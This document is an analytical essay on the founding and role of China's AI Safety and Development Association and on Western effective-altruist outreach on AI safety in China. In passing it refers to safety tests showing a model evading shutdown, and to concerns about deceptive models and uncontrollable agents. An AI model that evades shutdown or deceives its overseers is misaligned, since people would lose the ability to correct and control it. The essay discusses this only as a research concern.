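CnAISDA launched fifteen months after the Bletchley summit. The first public sign of a Chinese institute came in June 2024, at BAAI's annual conference. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, commented on the idea during a panel, and several of the Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm. Some of the panellists may have had the same idea long before. A month later, the party's Third Plenum promised a system for supervising AI safety, which some observers took as a hint that an institute was coming.

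By then several groups wanted to become China's national AI safety institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, one of the groups started in Shanghai in July, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance opened under Zeng's direction in September. Websites appeared that claimed to represent the national institute. According to Singer and colleagues, people were arguing about what form the institute should take, who should lead it and who should belong to it.

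That September, Zeng also showed a slide at the United Nations that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. The network's name is an exact translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. DigiChina found a website with the same Chinese name that the Internet Archive had first captured that month. In late October and early November, experts in Beijing were still saying that China hadn't announced an institute. The name therefore existed about five months before the launch, possibly before anyone had settled the membership. The published list of members included Zeng's employer, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but not Zeng's Beijing institute or the Shanghai group.

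At the Seoul summit in May 2024, before China had a safety institute, a group of governments agreed to link theirs in an international network. China attended the summit but didn't join the agreement. The network first met in San Francisco that November with ten members, including Kenya and Singapore, and Chinese participation was limited to individual experts at some of the sessions. DigiChina reported several guesses about why China wasn't a member. Chinese bureaucracy may have moved slowly, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded countries, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and not being invited.

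Canada, France and India had meanwhile set up safety institutes by dividing the work among existing organisations instead of creating a new agency. When the French and Indian governments announced their institutes in January 2025, neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. The Chinese founders organised CnAISDA as a network of existing bodies, as the French had, but kept the concern with catastrophic risks that had motivated the British.

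### The launch in Paris

A few days before the Paris summit of February 2025, DigiChina examined CnAISDA's new website. The site was only in English and had many dead links. It named ten experts without giving their roles, and there was no director. The summit's official list of side events described CnAISDA as the Chinese equivalent of a safety institute.

CnAISDA had eight members: Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Unlike the others, CCID has little to do with AI. It belongs to the industry ministry and does administrative work for industry bodies such as the national semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might do the same for CnAISDA, or that it might be there to argue for development in a group where many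 people worry about safety.

CnAISDA's main function is to represent China in conversations with foreign institutes. It wasn't set up to test models or impose requirements on developers, and it uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number. The network structure was politically convenient because the government didn't have to choose a winner among the rival bidders. The name is also diplomatic, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

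The founders circulated six proposals at the launch. They wanted the United Nations to be the central forum for AI governance, and safety institutes to share their methods and discuss common risks. They also wanted scientists to agree on red lines, and the world to have a way to stop dangerous models from spreading. Singer and colleagues reproduce the proposals in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ slightly on early warning. In English, the founders asked for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. In Chinese, they asked for early warning about such systems but didn't mention thresholds. The English version is somewhat firmer because testers can measure whether a model has crossed a threshold. Both versions mention existential risk, so the founders weren't hiding the subject from Chinese readers.

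Fu Ying introduced CnAISDA to an international audience in an article for the *South China Morning Post*. In it, she defended open models against a warning from the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio that releasing powerful ones could lead to catastrophe. She argued that open models may be easier to misuse, but that outsiders can find their faults more easily. Her argument is in some tension with the founders' proposal to stop dangerous models from spreading.

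She also wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but didn't say from which part of the government. Singer and colleagues guessed it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's powerful economic planning agency. In October 2025 the same three reported in AI Frontiers that a commission official had publicly confirmed the government's backing. Their guess now looks more likely, though "backing" could mean anything from permission to funding.

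### Two appearances in Shanghai

Singer and colleagues had proposed testing CnAISDA by whether China's top leaders engaged seriously with frontier safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and whether concrete commitments followed.

There was certainly more talk about AI safety. According to AI Safety in China, CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on the subject, where the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned that people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CnAISDA also held panels where Chinese and foreign experts discussed how countries might verify one another's compliance with AI agreements, and what could go wrong when many AI agents interact. According to AI Frontiers, many in the audience were probably hearing about these subjects for the first time.

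CnAISDA's commitments mostly repeated those that 17 Chinese companies had made in December 2024, with a little more about frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek had signed the first version but not the second. An October assessment found that CnAISDA still had no staff or budget of its own and concluded that it had taken little substantive action.

CnAISDA's event at the 2026 conference was smaller and more technical. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, describes a closed evening workshop on 18 July for more than 70 people. They included delegates from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and on automating tests of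 frontier models. He named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over systems that work on long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory explained a scheme for grading how mature an organisation's safety capabilities are.

The account comes from a co-host and doesn't record any disagreement. It is nonetheless revealing that, seventeen months after CnAISDA's launch, the participants spent part of the evening discussing what role a safety research institution should have.

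CnAISDA now says that it will "continue to advance research" on evaluating frontier models, a technical role it didn't appear to have in 2025. The work it has presented was done by its members, and no published model test seems to carry CnAISDA's own name. Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and BAAI were all testing models before CnAISDA existed. As a network without staff, it could do little more than present some of that work to a foreign audience, but that is useful if Chinese and foreign testers are ever to accept one another's results.

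Two days before the workshop, and in the same city, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The Chinese government badly wanted this organisation, and secured it a founding agreement between states and a headquarters in Shanghai. The organisation's declared purpose includes safety, but Xi presented it chiefly as a response to poorer countries that want a share in AI.

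### The China-US dialogue of 2026

On 20 September 2026, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, agreed in New York to set up a dialogue on AI. It looked very much like the one CnAISDA had been founded to join. The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade* reported that the Americans wanted each country to notify the other of incidents that affected national security. Bessent also hoped to agree on a list of the main dangers. His examples included "uncontrollable agents" and hackers who work for no government, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

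Trump and Xi approved the plan later that week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count, or what should happen after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

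The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This would extend the promise that Xi and Joe Biden made in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese version was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi proposed that the two countries work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported a Chinese promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

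Before the trip, Bessent had also wanted the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Safety institutes do this kind of work, but neither AsiaOne nor EconoTimes mentions CnAISDA. The Business Times names two Chinese negotiators, He and the trade official Li Chenggang.

CnAISDA's absence from the reports has an ordinary explanation. The Treasury leads on the American side, so China sent the vice-premier who deals with the Treasury, and the reports don't mention the American testing centre either. CnAISDA's experts could also have advised the vice-premier's team without any journalist hearing of it. Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua has discussed AI and national security with American think tanks for years, and some of that talk may have reached officials, though no public evidence shows that it did. American sanctions may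 also make a formal role harder. In March 2025 Washington put BAAI, one of CnAISDA's eight members, on a list of organisations to which Americans may not transfer technology. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers expected it to discourage technical exchanges whose legal limits are unclear.

### Did the idea spread without a treaty?

Singer and colleagues argue, based on CnAISDA, that foreign ideas about AI safety can spread "naturally" to a country with a different political system, without a treaty or formal international institution, as long as the ideas suit that country's interests. They advise foreigners to spend less effort on formal structures and more on technical ideas that Chinese experts can build into their own institutions.

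The founders' choice of subject is strong evidence for this. By January 2025 they could have copied France or India and launched a safety institute that never mentioned runaway AI, which would presumably have got them into the same meetings. They wrote about existential risk, and the simplest explanation is that they cared about it. A second piece of evidence is perhaps stronger. When Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for frontier risks in 2025, it used Inspect, a testing program written by the British institute. No treaty required the laboratory to use Inspect; it did so because the program was useful.

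The paper also offers a less flattering explanation, that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to be included in international talks on AI safety. This accounts for the launch abroad, the English-only website and the missing budget, which a government alarmed about its own companies' models would have had little reason to choose. The timing also fits, since the launch came three months after the San Francisco meeting that left China out.

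Later events mostly support this explanation. If the government wanted a seat, its interest should have faded as the seat lost value. The seat began losing value almost at once. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the future. The United States then removed the word "safety" from its institute's name, and neither the Carnegie study nor the later article reports that the international network admitted China. CnAISDA continued to appear once a year in Shanghai, while the government had its foreign minister back a different organisation. This is roughly what one would expect if CnAISDA costs little to maintain and is occasionally useful.

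Both explanations can be right because they are about different people. A group of scholars wanted an institute because they feared catastrophe, and officials allowed it because it would help China abroad. Singer and colleagues come close to saying this. They also suggest that the group may be influencing the leadership, citing the Politburo's April 2025 study session. That is possible, but TC260 had raised similar worries in its first framework, five months before CnAISDA's launch, so officials had a source much closer to them.

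The founding of China's AI safety institute can also be explained with little reference to foreigners. The State Council declared in 2017 that China would take an active part in governing AI worldwide. CAICT published a framework on AI security in 2018, before the international AI safety community had taken its present form. In 2019 Fu Ying led work on a set of principles, including that AI should be safe and controllable, and Xue chaired the committee that wrote the ethical norms of 2021. Domestic politics also explains the shape of CnAISDA very well. Rivalry among institutions made a network attractive, and the leadership had reason to avoid binding tests because it wanted economic growth.

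Domestic causes don't explain why CnAISDA appeared when it did, or why its founders called it China's version of a safety institute. The study records no Chinese proposal for such a body before Bletchley. Some of the domestic thinking also already drew on foreign ideas. In 2021, for example, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen took their argument about machine motives from Nick Bostrom. Without the summit, China would probably still have had its safety papers and TC260's framework, but it is hard to see how CnAISDA would have come about.

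The idea of an AI safety institute spread to China only in part. Britain founded its institute largely to test models. China adopted the name and the subject, which were the easiest parts to adopt, but testing stayed with the laboratories and think tanks that were already doing it.

I also disagree with the word "naturally". There was no treaty, but an intergovernmental summit played a part, as did a formal network that China had not been allowed, or had not managed, to join. People from other countries also took deliberate steps. An American nonprofit collected the signatures in 2023, the British government invited China although many people told it not to, and Tegmark's remarks in Beijing prompted the first public enthusiasm for a Chinese institute.

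## Bringing effective altruism and Western safety work to China: does it help or backfire?

CnAISDA came about partly because foreigners deliberately worked to interest China in AI safety. Effective altruists had debated since at least 2018 how far such efforts should go. Their movement had supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety in the West, so anyone who introduced the subject to China could easily introduce the movement too.

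80,000 Hours, one of the best-known effective altruism organisations, which advises people on careers that do good, recommended caution in its 2018 guide *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*. It urged readers to become specialists on China but argued against "outreach" there. It wanted at least ten effective altruists with several years' experience of China, about four of them working on AI. It thought that trying to build a large effective altruism community there would probably be unhelpful, and preferred a few close relationships with Chinese experts.

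Much of what happened afterwards didn't depend on this advice. Western ideas about AI safety have reached China through books, student groups, fellowships, grants, meetings and published research, and effective altruists controlled only some of these.

### Books and posts

Chinese readers could buy some of the main books fairly early. CITIC Press, a large state-owned publisher, brought out Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015 as *超级智能*. It later published Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* as *AI新生* (roughly "AI: a new life"). *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, appeared as *危崖*. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, gpcn credited the growing group of people working on China and global problems with helping support the translations of Russell's and Ord's books. The post still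 warned against broad outreach but mentioned plans for more translations.

A Chinese publisher usually translates a foreign book because it expects the book to sell. Effective altruists could recommend a title or help with terminology, but they could hardly have kept *Superintelligence* out of China.

Brian Tse of Concordia has worked on this channel more directly. He wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter and, according to GovAI, was advising several AI authors on publishing in China. Chinese editors have also sought out Western writers. In a comment on *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, one writer described publishing an article on existential risk with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in a Chinese academic newspaper, which had approached them after they wrote for *Time*.

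### Groups, fellowships and grants

Organised effective altruism in China has been small. In 2018 a WeChat group for Chinese speakers had around 100 members, and 80,000 Hours listed meetups in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Taipei. In 2023 Lao Mein found that the forums of a network called Tianxia were open only to invited members, most of them expatriates, but he admitted he should probably look harder for discussions among Chinese people in China.

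The best-documented recent group is AI Safety Hong Kong, which described its work in a funding application on Manifund, a website where projects ask for donations. It reports that its monthly reading groups draw 20 to 25 people and that its online events sometimes get 200 or more registrations. It is also helping to start a group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Its team includes the managing director of Effective Altruism Hong Kong, so its link with the movement is open. However, Hong Kong has its own laws on associations, so a reading group there is little evidence of what students could organise in Beijing.

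Some organisers keep their distance from the movement's global organisation. *Looking for co-organizers to start an EA awareness group*, an appeal written partly in Chinese, advises running a group as independently of that organisation as possible.

Fellowships can avoid some of these difficulties by training people abroad. The Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship* offered five years of tuition, an annual stipend of $40,000 at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. The institute has paused the programme to reconsider its direction and hasn't said when it might resume. A fellowship like this can produce people who understand both countries, but it doesn't create jobs for them in China.

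Foreign grants are easier to trace in other fields than in AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded several groups that work on farm animal welfare in China. Public records of comparable grants to AI safety groups on the mainland are hard to find.

### Meetings and published research

Nick Bostrom, the writer most closely associated with the idea of dangerous superintelligence, spoke in June 2017 at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin, which China's science ministry hosted with other government bodies. According to 80,000 Hours, Jack Ma of Alibaba and Robin Li of Baidu also spoke. The congress took place a year before effective altruists in the West were advising one another to be careful. Scientists later met in smaller, more private settings, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

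Published research spreads with even less organisation. A doctoral student in Hefei can read a new paper from Anthropic or Berkeley the day it comes out and run the same experiment that week, without anyone introducing them to effective altruism. Most of the borrowing in Chinese safety papers, from Constitutional AI to the British institute's testing software, could have happened this way.

Some Chinese writers also developed the argument themselves. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding translated a long essay by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang on why people should take superintelligence seriously. The essay is the kind of text that sceptics of translation had hoped for, written by a Chinese philosopher for Chinese readers, although the newsletter's title makes Zhao sound like a local version of a Western thinker.

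### What supporters hope to gain

China trains many machine-learning researchers, and even a small proportion of them would add a lot to a field as small as AI safety. One commenter on *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* described a team of about ten people who had been trying for several years to build the field in China. The commenter thought the team was severely short of money and especially of people, so each additional capable helper would make a very large difference. The commenter clearly sympathised with the team and reported no results, but the basic reasoning is sound, because a first course or supervisor can matter more than a fiftieth.

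A shared vocabulary would also help. If testers in Shanghai and London mean the same thing by "self-replication", they can compare results and perhaps agree on a limit. The yellow and red lines in the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia should be fairly easy for a Western developer to understand. But a shared phrase can also hide a disagreement, as "loss of control" may already do.

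The most ambitious hope is to influence elite opinion. Lao Mein said that ideas usually reach the Communist Party through experts, conversations with engineer friends, the general mood among scientists in a field, and opinion pieces by influential writers. If he is right, persuading 50 respected scientists would do more than reaching a million readers. In *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, he argued for paying technical researchers mainly because they could influence what other experts, and eventually officials, took seriously, which he expected to matter more than their results.

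China's leaders have become more outspoken about AI risk since a few eminent scientists took up the issue. That fits the theory, but nobody outside the leadership can tell which conversations changed anyone's mind.

### Bad translations that last

The main argument against translating too early is that first impressions are hard to undo. 80,000 Hours, for example, initially promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. It later concluded that this was usually not the best option, but years of corrections didn't stop people from associating the organisation with it, as old articles stay online and readers repeat them. In China, the authorities could also blacklist an organisation over a badly judged message, which would be almost impossible to reverse.

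The first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, shows how a translation can backfire. Its word for altruism implied considerable self-sacrifice. The whole phrase sounded foreign, and its ending, *zhuyi* (主义, "-ism"), made it sound like a political ideology. One possible translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by a single character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the video game *Resident Evil*. Readers reminded of the game would take a warning about human extinction less seriously.

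The examples in a text may also work poorly for Chinese readers. Western introductions to effective altruism often urge people to donate to charities in Africa, which few Chinese donors do. 80,000 Hours suggested that a Chinese author might quote Mozi, a philosopher of around 400 BCE who taught universal concern for all people, instead of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. One proposal on LessWrong was to recast alignment in the style of Communist Party slogans. Lao Mein told its author not to, saying Chinese officials would see the result as foreigners imitating a performance.

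He was even more opposed to translating *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's long fan fiction, which had drawn many English speakers into the field. He thought it would be painfully embarrassing in Chinese. A supporter of the translation replied that the book divides English readers too, and that this helps it attract the right ones. Another reader pointed out that this helps only if the book attracts the people the field needs. Many good programmers in California enjoy fan fiction, but if fewer of the best Chinese researchers do, the book would put off people the field needs.

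*Human Compatible* was a less risky choice. Russell is a leading computer scientist, and in the book he writes mostly about engineering and doesn't ask readers to join a movement. Huang Tiejun, a respected figure in China, also endorsed it. In an online discussion about the risks of translating AI safety work into Chinese, one participant warned that a poor version could stick in readers' minds. Someone from Russell's research centre at Berkeley replied that CITIC had just published a translation of the book. Nothing on record suggests that it damaged the field's reputation in China.

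Wang, a Chinese national living in the West, broadly agreed with the advice to begin with personal contacts, but objected that avoiding a rush doesn't mean translating nothing. Wang described how, when reading in English, searching for the meaning of an uncommon word meant missing the whole of the next sentence. Readers who rely on the English original may therefore also come away with a distorted version of the ideas, with nobody to correct it.

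Benjamin Todd, who co-wrote the 80,000 Hours guide, has since become more favourable to expansion, provided a capable team of native speakers leads it. This is close to Wang's position.

Clumsy translations of terms have been documented, but there is no documented case of a bad translation setting back AI safety research in China. Delay also has risks, because outdated descriptions persist whether or not anyone translates them. The current version of the guide still includes the claim that no Chinese organisation explicitly works on long-term AI safety, although Concordia has done so for years.

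### Altruism as an obstacle

In *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, Lao Mein called effective altruism a "toxic brand" in China and blamed the idea of altruism itself, not just the wording. He had heard Chinese people describe an American student's wish to change the world as childish and impractical. They respected someone who worked extra hard at a job, he wrote, but looked down on volunteers because they thought anyone whose time was valuable wouldn't give it away. He felt much the same about donating. He had once lived on $12,000 a year without hardship and saw no reason to give money to people who now lived better than that.

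Other forum readers offered explanations. One thought that many Chinese families remembered being deceived by people who claimed to act for the common good. Another suggested that state campaigns to promote selflessness had taught people to perform it, which made public do-gooders look suspicious. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses by online commenters. Lao Mein promised a detailed post with citations, which would strengthen his case.

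Figures on charitable giving partly support his view. ChinaTalk's totals for 2023 imply that individuals gave about $3 per person in China and $1,100 in the United States, a far wider gap than the one between the two countries' incomes. But these totals leave out help to relatives and neighbours, and they reflect the legal limits on independent charities. Some people who want to do good may also give little because they distrust registered charities.

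The popular interview in the magazine *Sanlian Life Week*, the usual counterexample, contradicts Lao Mein less directly than it seems to, because it was about AI safety. He also thought Chinese people were receptive to AI safety, and that they found it less strange than Westerners did. The interviewee's broader reply to *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* is more relevant. In it, the interviewee described knowing many young Chinese people, personally and online, who valued altruism and wanted to lead meaningful lives, and pointed out that most people in the West don't think about such things either.

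Lao Mein and the interviewee moved in different circles, so their accounts could both be accurate. No one seems to have surveyed Chinese AI researchers on whether appeals to altruism make them more or less interested in safety, and there is no documented case of a researcher abandoning the subject because of such an appeal.

Some effective altruists wanted to employ only people who would never work on making AI more capable, a condition that Lao Mein said Chinese researchers found repugnant. It would also be impractical in China, where the largest producer of safety papers, Shanghai AI Laboratory, also builds models. A foreign funder who applied the rule strictly would have to exclude many of the country's most productive safety researchers.

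### Foreign money and the overseas NGO law

China's law on foreign nonprofits took effect on 1 January 2017. It applies to foundations, think tanks and other nonprofits from outside the mainland, including Hong Kong, and gives them two legal ways to operate.

An organisation can open a representative office if it finds a Chinese government body willing to supervise its work and then registers with the police. It can instead run a temporary activity of up to a year with an eligible Chinese partner, such as a public institution, which files the plans with the police. Either way, it may not engage in political activities or, as 80,000 Hours noted, raise money in China. The police can question staff, enter offices and examine bank accounts.

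The law also bars anyone on the mainland from accepting funds from an unregistered foreign nonprofit to carry out activities on its behalf. Suppose an American charity paid a young researcher in Beijing to run a reading group on alignment. If the charity had neither registered nor filed the activity, both would be breaking the law, but the researcher would bear most of the risk because only the researcher would be within easy reach of the police.

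Academic cooperation is easier because foreign universities and institutes of science and engineering can work with their Chinese counterparts under separate rules. A joint paper by Berkeley and Tsinghua is much simpler to arrange than a grant to an independent Chinese nonprofit, which helps explain why Western influence is easier to find in China's safety papers than in its safety organisations.

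Besides compliance, critics of foreign funding worry about a political backlash. AI is a national priority in China, so if an American foundation spent millions of dollars on student groups and think tanks that urged caution, officials might reasonably see this as a foreign operation to weaken the country. They could then turn against frontier AI safety in general, including the work of Chinese professors who had never taken foreign money.

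There is no publicly documented case of Chinese authorities punishing an AI safety group for accepting foreign funds. This is only slightly reassuring, because officials can close something down without announcing it, and a group that fears trouble will avoid the money.

The effect on where people choose to work is easier to see. In 2025 two people with experience in China, who had been living on savings, sought about $5,000 to register a nonprofit that would connect Chinese and Western AI safety experts. One had worked on policy at ByteDance in Beijing. They explained in AI Governance Exchange's *AI Safety Bridge in China Seed Funding* that they had chosen Singapore because the Chinese government tightly controls nonprofits. They also declined to operate under an American sponsor because they would have lost their neutrality.

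The founders claimed to have advised several organisations that were talking to China without understanding how its government worked. They wouldn't name any that could publicly vouch for them, so an outsider can't judge how useful the advice was. Being based in Singapore let them accept foreign donations and meet researchers from both countries, many of whom couldn't easily travel to the other. But it also made them one more organisation outside China, and they described their main aim as building international connections rather than domestic influence.

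Experience in other fields suggests that official approval matters more than the foreign origin of the money. The British animal charity RSPCA, which had a grant from Coefficient Giving, worked with a Chinese government agency on China's first comprehensive animal welfare standards. 80,000 Hours cites a nuclear security centre in China that the Chinese and American governments both funded directly and that could train about 2,000 people a year. Nuclear material is at least as sensitive as AI, but the governments negotiated that project openly, to guard material that both wanted to protect. A private grant to study whether China should slow its AI development would look very different.

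### Safety as a way to hold China back

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models. Six months after the restrictions began, Lao Mein asked readers to imagine a Chinese scientist telling a friend in the Politburo that a few fringe Americans wanted a treaty to limit AI, while their government was doing its best to cripple AI in China. Nobody would want to be the scientist who then had to add that these Americans were acting in good faith and had even promised not to widen their lead.

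Lao Mein argued in both posts that China wanted to win, and in *AI Safety in China: Part 2* that it would accept a treaty restricting AI only if the treaty left China ahead. One reader called this a caricature and replied that China's leaders were suspicious because they saw the chip restrictions as an attempt to suppress the country's development. The reader thought China could still agree to a slowdown if the United States verifiably stopped its own progress too, but this would be difficult to arrange.

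OpenAI added to the suspicion in 2023 by refusing to open accounts for people with mainland Chinese or Hong Kong phone numbers. Engineers there could read the company's warnings about powerful AI but were barred from using its models. Lao Mein thought the restriction had hurt public knowledge of GPT-4 in China, and commenters disagreed about whether American law required it.

China Daily and the foreign ministry responded with hostility to American calls in September 2026 for slower AI development. But they were reacting to a proposed slowdown, not to safety work in general. TC260's framework of the same month treats both deceptive models and foreign export controls as risks, so officials can evidently resent the controls and still worry about the models.

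There is no documented case of Chinese authorities cancelling a safety project because they thought it served American interests. Foreigners can still reduce that risk by separating the technical work from the politics of who should slow down. A Chinese laboratory can repeat a test that shows a model evading shutdown and get the same result without trusting the people who designed it, but it would have to take a promise of American restraint largely on trust.

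### Suspicion in the United States

Western groups can also lose support at home because of their contact with China, and this danger has the clearest documented case. On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel at the US Capitol on the existential threat from AI. The speakers were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the Montreal researcher David Krueger, and two of China's best-known voices on AI safety, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. Zeng and Xue took part online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue heads, reported that all four considered uncontrollable AI a plausible outcome rather than science fiction.

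Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that, before the panel began, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had criticised Sanders for including scientists from China. Sanders answered that if Donald Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, leading scientists from the two countries could do the same. Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, reported that Fox News then accused him of "cozying up" to Chinese officials and that a *Washington Post* editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

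The strongest accusation came three weeks later, when the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) described the panel as the culmination of a foreign influence campaign. It pointed out that Xue is a counsellor to China's State Council and that both men had often appeared in Chinese state media. Zeng, for example, had used one of Xi's foreign-policy slogans in a 2022 China Daily article.

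These facts show that the two scientists are close to the Chinese state, which neither of them hides. They don't show that Beijing arranged the invitation or told them what to say. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, campaigns for American dominance in AI computing, and much of its report concerns opposition to data centres. Sanders had proposed a moratorium on new data centres a month before the panel, so critics could easily link his domestic policy to the scientists' warnings. A technical workshop without a senator would probably have attracted much less attention.

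The political damage seems limited so far. There is no public sign that Tegmark or Krueger lost funding or had to give up a project because of the panel. Less than five months later, Bessent himself agreed to set up a dialogue on AI with China. He may see government talks as different from a panel run by a political opponent, but the controversy didn't rule out official contact.

Ties to China can hurt a person's career even without any controversy. 80,000 Hours warned readers that a background in China, and possibly even a visit, could exclude them from some Western government jobs. As a result, the people best able to explain Chinese AI safety to Western officials may have the most trouble getting jobs in those governments.

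In December 2025 the Human Rights Foundation criticised Western universities and public funders for collaborating with Chinese AI laboratories. One of its examples was a British research programme at the University of Bath that listed Zhejiang Lab as an international partner, although the lab also partners with six Chinese military institutes. The programme wasn't about AI safety, but a joint safety project could easily meet the same objection, because Chinese safety research often takes place in state-backed laboratories that do many other things.

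### Lao Mein's forecast and his advice

In April 2023 Lao Mein predicted that if things continued as they were, China would still have no AI safety field in five years. That period ends in April 2028, but it is already fairly clear that China has a field by any ordinary definition. Chinese groups now publish dozens of frontier safety papers a month, Tsinghua has a research hub, and TC260 has a working group on the subject.

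But he was forecasting what would happen if expatriates and effective altruists did nearly all the field-building. Instead, Chinese professors, state laboratories and standards bodies took up the subject in large numbers. He had underestimated how many of them were already interested and how quickly others would join. He was more accurate about careers, since jobs devoted to AI safety are still scarce outside universities, companies and the state.

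He also advised people to separate AI safety from effective altruism. The field has mostly grown this way, and an engineer in China can now work on deceptive models for years without hearing of effective altruism. Shanghai AI Laboratory writes about "trustworthy AI" and TC260 about *anquan*, and neither needs a theory of how to do the most good. Concordia presents itself as a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance.

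This record is consistent with his advice but doesn't prove that his reasons for it were right. Effective altruism also had problems unrelated to Chinese culture. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's most prominent donors, was later convicted of fraud. Many Western researchers also became less eager to use the label. Because no large Chinese group tried to promote AI safety under the movement's name, nobody knows how badly that would have gone.

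Hardly anyone seems to have tried Lao Mein's proposal to overpay technical researchers, at least with philanthropic money. The field grew anyway, because universities and laboratories already paid researchers who could switch to safety work.

### Other causes of the growth

Effective altruists and Concordia wanted China to have an AI safety field, and it now has one. At least three other developments would have produced much of the same growth, so the field's existence doesn't by itself show that their outreach worked.

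ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew machine-learning researchers everywhere towards large models, and this brought more of their papers into Concordia's count. It explains the early growth particularly well, because the monthly number of papers had more than doubled by spring 2024, before the Third Plenum made AI safety a party commitment.

State policy could have sustained the growth after that. Once safety appeared in party decisions and national standards, professors could cite them in grant applications, and companies needed people who understood the tests. Outreach may have influenced some of the policy, in which case the two causes overlap. But Chinese officials had their own reasons to supervise chatbots, and TC260's detailed rules of early 2024 were mostly about political content.

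Of the explanations other than outreach, open publication is the hardest to rule out. OpenAI, Anthropic and university groups publish their methods online, and Chinese researchers in every branch of AI read these papers closely. A Chinese paper that improves on a Western alignment method may be evidence of Western influence but not of outreach, because its authors may never have met a field-builder.

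Comparing people who attended a fellowship with people who didn't wouldn't show whether the fellowship had an effect either, because those who apply are already interested in the subject. If 30 students complete a course on alignment and ten later publish on it, some of those ten would have published without the course. A fairer comparison would follow applicants who narrowly won a place and those who narrowly missed one. No Chinese programme appears to have published such a comparison.

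The case that outreach made a difference is stronger where there is specific evidence of its influence. Tse and Ng of Concordia helped write Peking University's survey of alignment, which Chinese students can use as an introduction to the field. Concordia also co-wrote the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory had the engineers to test models itself, but Concordia's staff knew the Western safety frameworks well and had spent years explaining them in China. In both cases, the people who brought the ideas worked inside a Chinese project under Chinese names, much as the cautious advice of 2018 recommended.
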